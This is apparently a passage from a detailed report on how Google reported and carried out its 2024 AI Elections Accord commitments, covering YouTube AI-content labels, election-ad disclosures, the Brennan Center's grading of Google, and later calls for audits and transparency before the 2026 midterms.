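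In October 2026 the uploader does the same thing. If the file still has C2PA metadata showing that AI generated it, YouTube should apply a label that the uploader cannot remove. Without the metadata, YouTube's detection system has to recognize the clip from other signals before a label appears directly below the video, and the uploader may be able to remove that label. If the system misses the clip, viewers see no more than they did in 2024.

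The candidate's position has improved more clearly. If they have signed up for likeness detection, YouTube can find the clip, perhaps before many people have watched it. They still have to request removal, and YouTube still weighs satire and public interest before deciding. If the uploader pays to run the clip as an election ad, disclosure still starts with the advertiser ticking a checkbox, as it did in 2024.

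### How often YouTube labels AI content

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, produced the best measurements by posting AI content on several platforms and counting the labels. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a smaller test with a video from OpenAI's Sora.

| Test | Sample | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on YouTube and four other platforms | The five platforms together labeled 169, or 33% |
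| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | Only YouTube labeled it, inside the description |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos, posted across five platforms | YouTube labeled roughly 50% |

The Post's result makes YouTube's labeling look better than it was. The result comes from a single clip, and YouTube did not label another Sora video that Indicator uploaded that autumn. YouTube's label on the Post's clip did not mention AI. Like the other seven platforms, YouTube also removed the Content Credentials from the file, so nobody who downloaded it could check where it came from.

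In the March 2026 audit, LinkedIn and Pinterest did better than YouTube, at 67%, while TikTok labeled about a third and Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. YouTube labeled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. But it missed half of the videos from Google's own Veo, according to an Indicator passage quoted in beSpacific's *YouTube stops hiding its AI labels*. This is hard to excuse, since Google controls both Veo and YouTube and can connect them without another company's help.

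Kuipers studied more than 12,000 YouTube Shorts and TikTok videos with AI-related hashtags and found that YouTube also often labeled videos that did not meet its own criteria. Most of its labels appeared where few viewers would look, except for a small number on sensitive videos. However, creators who add an AI hashtag are already fairly open about using AI, so this sample provides little information about people who want to deceive.

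All these tests took place before YouTube introduced automatic labels in May 2026, and none gives a separate rate for election videos. Someone trying to deceive viewers might also remove metadata before uploading and so avoid labels more often than the testers did.

### The missing figures for election ads

There is no comparable rate for Google's election ads. *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections* (Brookings, 2025) describes an attempt by New York University researchers to build an archive of AI use in US political communications. They searched political ads in Google's Ads Transparency Center and Meta's Ad Library by hand for a small gray line that read "digitally created". When they exported the data to search it by keyword, it did not include the AI labels.

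The researchers collected 71 examples from all sources, including the Biden robocall and Donald Trump's social media posts. These examples can't be used to calculate a disclosure rate for Google because the researchers did not know how many ads contained AI.

In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, Google listed its ad disclosures and YouTube labels but did not say how many election ads it had rejected for hiding their use of AI, or how many election videos it had labeled. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Google permanently suspended more than 700,000 advertiser accounts in 2024 under a policy against impersonating public figures, brands or organizations. That policy is aimed at ads that trick people out of money or personal information, and the total is not specific to elections or AI.

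The New York University researchers proposed adding a yes-or-no field to the downloadable ad data to show whether each ad used synthetic content. Google has collected that answer from election advertisers since it introduced the checkbox in July 2024.

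## How compliance was reported, graded and followed up

The accord's signatories had no duty to report and no auditor, so most of what outsiders know about Google's compliance comes from Google. The company described its work in a letter to Senator Mark Warner in June 2024 (the Warner reply), an entry in the progress update on the accord's website that September, and an email to the Brennan Center in January 2025. The Center graded all three accounts and gave Google the highest possible score.

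### Warner's questions and Google's answers

In May 2024 Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told reporters it was time for AI companies to "show us the beef", CyberScoop reported. David Vorhaus, Google's director for global election integrity, told the same outlet that the company did not necessarily have everything right and would "welcome the external scrutiny".

On 14 May Warner wrote to all 26 companies that had signed by then (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024). He addressed Google's copy to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Warner, 2024), and Isakowitz answered the nine questions for Google on 3 June. Some answers, including those on watermarks and ad disclosures, were detailed, but others did not address what Warner had asked.

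| What Warner asked | What Google answered | What the answer left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What public education had it started in countries voting that year, and what was the engagement rate? | A list of campaigns, and how often YouTube had shown its US election panels: over four billion times in 2020, and over two billion in 2022 with public service announcements included | Any engagement figure for 2024 |
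| How had it worked with candidates and officials on misuse of its products, and on authenticating their own media? | Account security, training and free security keys | AI misuse and media authentication |
| Had it developed widely available tools to detect and track AI content? | A reference to its first answer, on watermarks and labels | Any way to track how a fake spreads |
| Did it have separate reporting tools for public figures? | YouTube's general complaint processes | Whether public figures had their own |
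| How could victims report fakes made with Google's models? | Feedback tools in Gemini and Search Labs, and a form for legal removals | Any process designed for impersonation victims |
| Would it join a common database of violating content? | Its membership of industry groups | A yes or no |

Isakowitz wrote before most of the year's big elections had finished, so nobody could expect complete figures. But Google had already run a campaign before Indonesia's election that year, and could have reported how many people that campaign reached. The older numbers also measure how often YouTube displayed a panel, not how often people read or clicked on it.

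Google had given away more than 150,000 Titan security keys, small devices that protect an account even if someone steals its password, and had partnered with the International Foundation for Electoral Systems to train people at high risk of hacking. This work was useful because it makes a candidate's email harder to break into, but it does not help the candidate prove that a recording is fake, which Warner had asked about.

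Google's silence on the database is harder to understand. A shared database would let a platform that removed a fake warn the others, so they would not each have to find it themselves. The companies had only promised to explore ways of sharing such information, so Google could have turned Warner down without breaking the accord.

### Education and industry cooperation

Google did more on public education than its missing figures suggest. In the European Union, it ran a "prebunking" campaign with its subsidiary Jigsaw and the company Moonshot to teach people to recognize common manipulation tactics before encountering them. YouTube promoted a media literacy campaign called HitPause on its EU homepage and added Vietnamese and Chinese versions of its US election panels. In India, Google supported Shakti, a group of news publishers and fact-checkers that shared findings on misinformation, including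 deepfakes. Shakti also trained newsrooms to detect deepfakes, so it was probably the project closest to the accord's purpose.

For commitments 5 to 7, on cooperation, transparency and outside experts, Google mostly cited memberships and publications. It belonged to the Partnership on AI, MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum, which work on AI safety in general, and to C2PA, which is much more relevant to faked media. It published its policies, its research on watermarks and its findings about hostile groups. It was tracking more than 270 of these groups, from over 50 countries. It also trained campaigns, journalists and civil society groups to use its tools. Isakowitz presented the accord as an addition to a "long track record of collaboration", which is another reason to doubt that the accord prompted much of this work.

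### A shorter update and a one-line answer

Google's entry in the AI Elections Accord's progress update for February to September 2024 is much shorter than the Warner reply. Google put commitments 1 to 4 under one heading and 5 to 7 under another. Commitment 8, on public education, has no heading and gets only part of a sentence about supporting the Global Fact Check Fund and "media literacy efforts".

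In December 2024 the Brennan Center asked Google for a statement on its progress, preferably addressing the commitments by number. Michael Appel replied for Google by email on 17 January 2025. On the accord, he wrote that the Center already seemed to have "our latest update" and linked to the progress update. The rest of the long email covers separate commitments Google made to the White House in 2023. Some of it concerns elections, including a statement that Google was continually testing which election questions Gemini would answer and how people might misuse its most advanced models in elections.

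Google had a chance to report on how its measures had performed in the American presidential election of 5 November 2024. Instead, it sent a link to the progress update, which was written before the election and stops in September.

### How the Brennan Center graded the companies

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (13 February 2025) graded what each company had said about each of the eight commitments at each of the three reporting opportunities. The researchers gave "met" for specific actions that covered most of what the accord listed, "partially met" for vague or incomplete evidence, and "not met" if the company provided nothing. They marked commitments that made no sense for a company's products as not applicable. The composite score for each commitment was the best of the three grades.

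The researchers assumed good faith and used no outside information to verify the companies' claims, according to *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), a Brennan Center appendix on the method. A grade of "met" therefore means that a company described relevant work in enough detail. A grade of "not met" may mean only that a company did not report its work, since 65.5% of those grades went to companies that had not submitted a report.

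While 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, only 12 of the 27 answered the Center, and fewer than half contributed to the progress update. Across these three opportunities to report, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of their commitments. Google was one of six companies that responded all three times, along with ElevenLabs, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. It received a composite score of "met" on all eight commitments.

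### Public education, graded three times

Commitment 8 shows how the method worked in Google's case.

| Report | What Google offered as evidence | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warner reply, June 2024 | Election panels, training, €25 million for media literacy, support for the Global Fact Check Fund | Met |
| Progress update, September 2024 | A general mention of support for fact-checking and media literacy | Partially met |
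| Email to the Brennan Center, January 2025 | A link to the progress update | Met |
| Composite score | The best of the three | Met |

The grade for the email looks like a mistake. Google added nothing on public education, so the link should have received the same "partially met" as the text it led to. The grade did not affect the composite score, because the Warner reply had already received a "met".

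A bigger problem is that the Brennan Center's main article is almost certainly wrong about where Google's €25 million went. It praised Google for giving the money to the Global Fact Check Fund. But Isakowitz wrote that the money helped launch the European Media and Information Fund, which had since paid for 70 projects in 24 countries, and he listed Google's support for the Global Fact Check Fund separately. The Center's own appendix also treats the two contributions as separate.

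The Center singled out this answer as a strong example of reporting, but its largest figure, the €25 million, is for a gift that Google announced in March 2021, nearly three years before it signed the accord. The accord cannot have caused that gift, although commitment 8 does not require the money to be new, and some of the projects may well have helped voters in 2024.

### Was the Center too generous to Google?

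The Brennan Center published its reasons for each grade, and they suggest that it held some other companies to a higher standard than Google. Amazon told Warner that it belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the Partnership on AI and two government-backed groups. The Center gave Amazon "partially met" on commitment 5 because it described no action beyond membership. Google's evidence for the same commitment in the progress update was also largely a list of memberships, but the Center graded it "met".

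ElevenLabs received only "partially met" on transparency, in part because it did not discuss publishing figures on its removals of deceptive election content. Google's three reports did not include such figures either. Google had shared research on watermarks, which ElevenLabs had not, so it may have deserved a better grade than ElevenLabs, but probably not full marks.

The Center also gave Google credit under commitment 7 for items from the White House part of Appel's email, including a $10 million fund for AI safety research and rewards for people who find security flaws. Both involve outside experts but have little to do with deceptive election content.

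None of this suggests that Google made anything up, and its reply to Warner was fuller than many companies' reports. But its perfect score is stronger evidence of extensive reporting than of action, and the grades don't show whether YouTube caught fakes in 2024.

### Did the accord change anything?

The Brennan Center found "no direct evidence" that AI-generated disinformation changed the outcome of any major election in 2024. Warner wrote in 2026 that the known attempts to influence the 2024 American elections this way had largely failed to have a meaningful effect.

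In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), written for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan judged that half the cases involved no intent to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones without AI at modest cost. Sam Stockwell and colleagues at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence in *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024) that AI disinformation had measurably altered the result of the American presidential election. They cautioned that this was inconclusive because there was too little data on how such content affects the way people vote.

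Incidents still occurred. Just Security listed faked videos of politicians endorsing their opponents, hundreds of unreliable AI-generated news sites, and disputes over whether recordings were authentic. Romania's Constitutional Court cited the extensive use of AI when it annulled the country's presidential election over evidence of Russian interference. But annulling an election because the process was compromised does not require proof that AI changed the result.

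The low level of harm does not show that the accord worked, because election outcomes are too crude a measure to detect a drop in the number of fakes. Suppose that 40 convincing fakes would have circulated in some country without the accord and changed no result, and that only 20 circulated with it. The accord would have halved the number of fakes, but the number of changed elections would be zero in both cases, as it would if the accord had achieved nothing.

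The quiet year may also have other explanations. Voters may have been hard to persuade, propagandists may have preferred older methods, and companies may have kept up safeguards they had planned anyway. Kapoor and Narayanan's finding about cost is a particular problem for the accord. If a propagandist can produce much the same deception with ordinary editing software, which the accord does not cover, even perfect compliance might not have prevented much deception.

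By the same reasoning, a successful fake would not prove that the accord had failed, which weakens some of the criticism of it. To estimate the accord's effect, researchers would have needed a comparison. For instance, they could have asked for fake pictures of candidates from signatories' image generators and from Midjourney, which did not sign, before and after February 2024. Even then, a difference might have had other causes, such as bad publicity or new state laws.

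The Center argued that the lack of a changed election result didn't settle the matter, because AI was already damaging the information voters rely on and attackers' methods would improve. This is a reasonable argument for better safeguards, but it isn't evidence of whether the accord's safeguards worked.

### Calls for audits and a successor

As the accord ran out, the Brennan Center proposed that the signatories to any future version pay into a common fund for independent audits. A board of experts from universities and civil society would supervise the auditors. A company would then have no direct control over its auditors, who could look for evidence behind the claims that the Center had to take on trust. The Center also wanted detailed instructions on what to report, since companies had chosen for themselves what to cover.

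The article in Just Security, published the same month, focused more on the time between elections. It recommended replacing temporary election measures with permanent, well-funded safety teams, testing products more thoroughly, and giving independent researchers better access to data. It also proposed formal advisory councils where outside experts could criticize company policy.

No successor to the accord had emerged by 17 June 2026, when 24 civil society organizations published Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026). They asked companies to commit, or recommit, to the accord's measures for future elections and to publish transparency reports before and after the November midterms. The reports would break down enforcement figures by the rule violated, the language of the content and how the company found it. Google had published no comparable reports in 2024.

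The organizations' letter recommends that chatbots decline questions about how to vote and send people to official sources, whereas Google was about to add voting information to Gemini.

### Warner's second round of letters

Warner returned to the subject on 16 March 2026, more than a year after the accord's commitments had ended, in letters to Google and other technology companies. He listed the accord, along with C2PA and state laws, among "some of the only meaningful interventions" available before the midterms.

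Warner had asked companies in 2024 what they were doing. In identical letters to Pichai and the other companies, Warner (2026) requested specific measures. He wanted platforms to check uploads for watermarks and credentials, keep a public database of election fakes that broke their rules, and promptly warn victims of impersonation. He wanted AI companies to give journalists a fast way to check whether a suspicious file came from their tools. He also repeated several ideas that Google had not properly answered in 2024, including separate reporting tools for public figures and help for candidates in authenticating their media.

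He asked for a public commitment to these measures. Google does not appear to have published a reply. By June, Bernard could compare new election statements from OpenAI and Anthropic, but for Google he had only its general elections page.

Google's midterm statement followed on 9 September. Richardson covered watermarks, Content Credentials, ad disclosures and YouTube labels, which are largely the subjects of the accord's first four commitments, but she did not mention the accord itself. She also did not commit to a public database or to reporting enforcement figures for the election. Google had evidently kept much of its 2024 program going without an agreement in force, which suggests the accord was not the main reason for it.

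The White House accord on AI safety later that month is also voluntary and signed by Google, but it calls for outside auditors. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described it as "morally binding".

In October, two weeks before the midterms, Warner said he had sent a "fairly testy letter" to 25 large technology companies (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*). He accused them of breaking a promise to take down or clearly label AI election fakes, and said, "They have hugely failed at this." If he meant the Munich accord, he overstated the commitment, because the signatories had promised only to seek to respond appropriately.

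The Brennan Center had stopped relying on what companies said about themselves. Abdiaziz Ahmed, who had sent out its questions in December 2024, and colleagues tested popular chatbots directly between February and August 2026, and again in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but that most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated it themselves.
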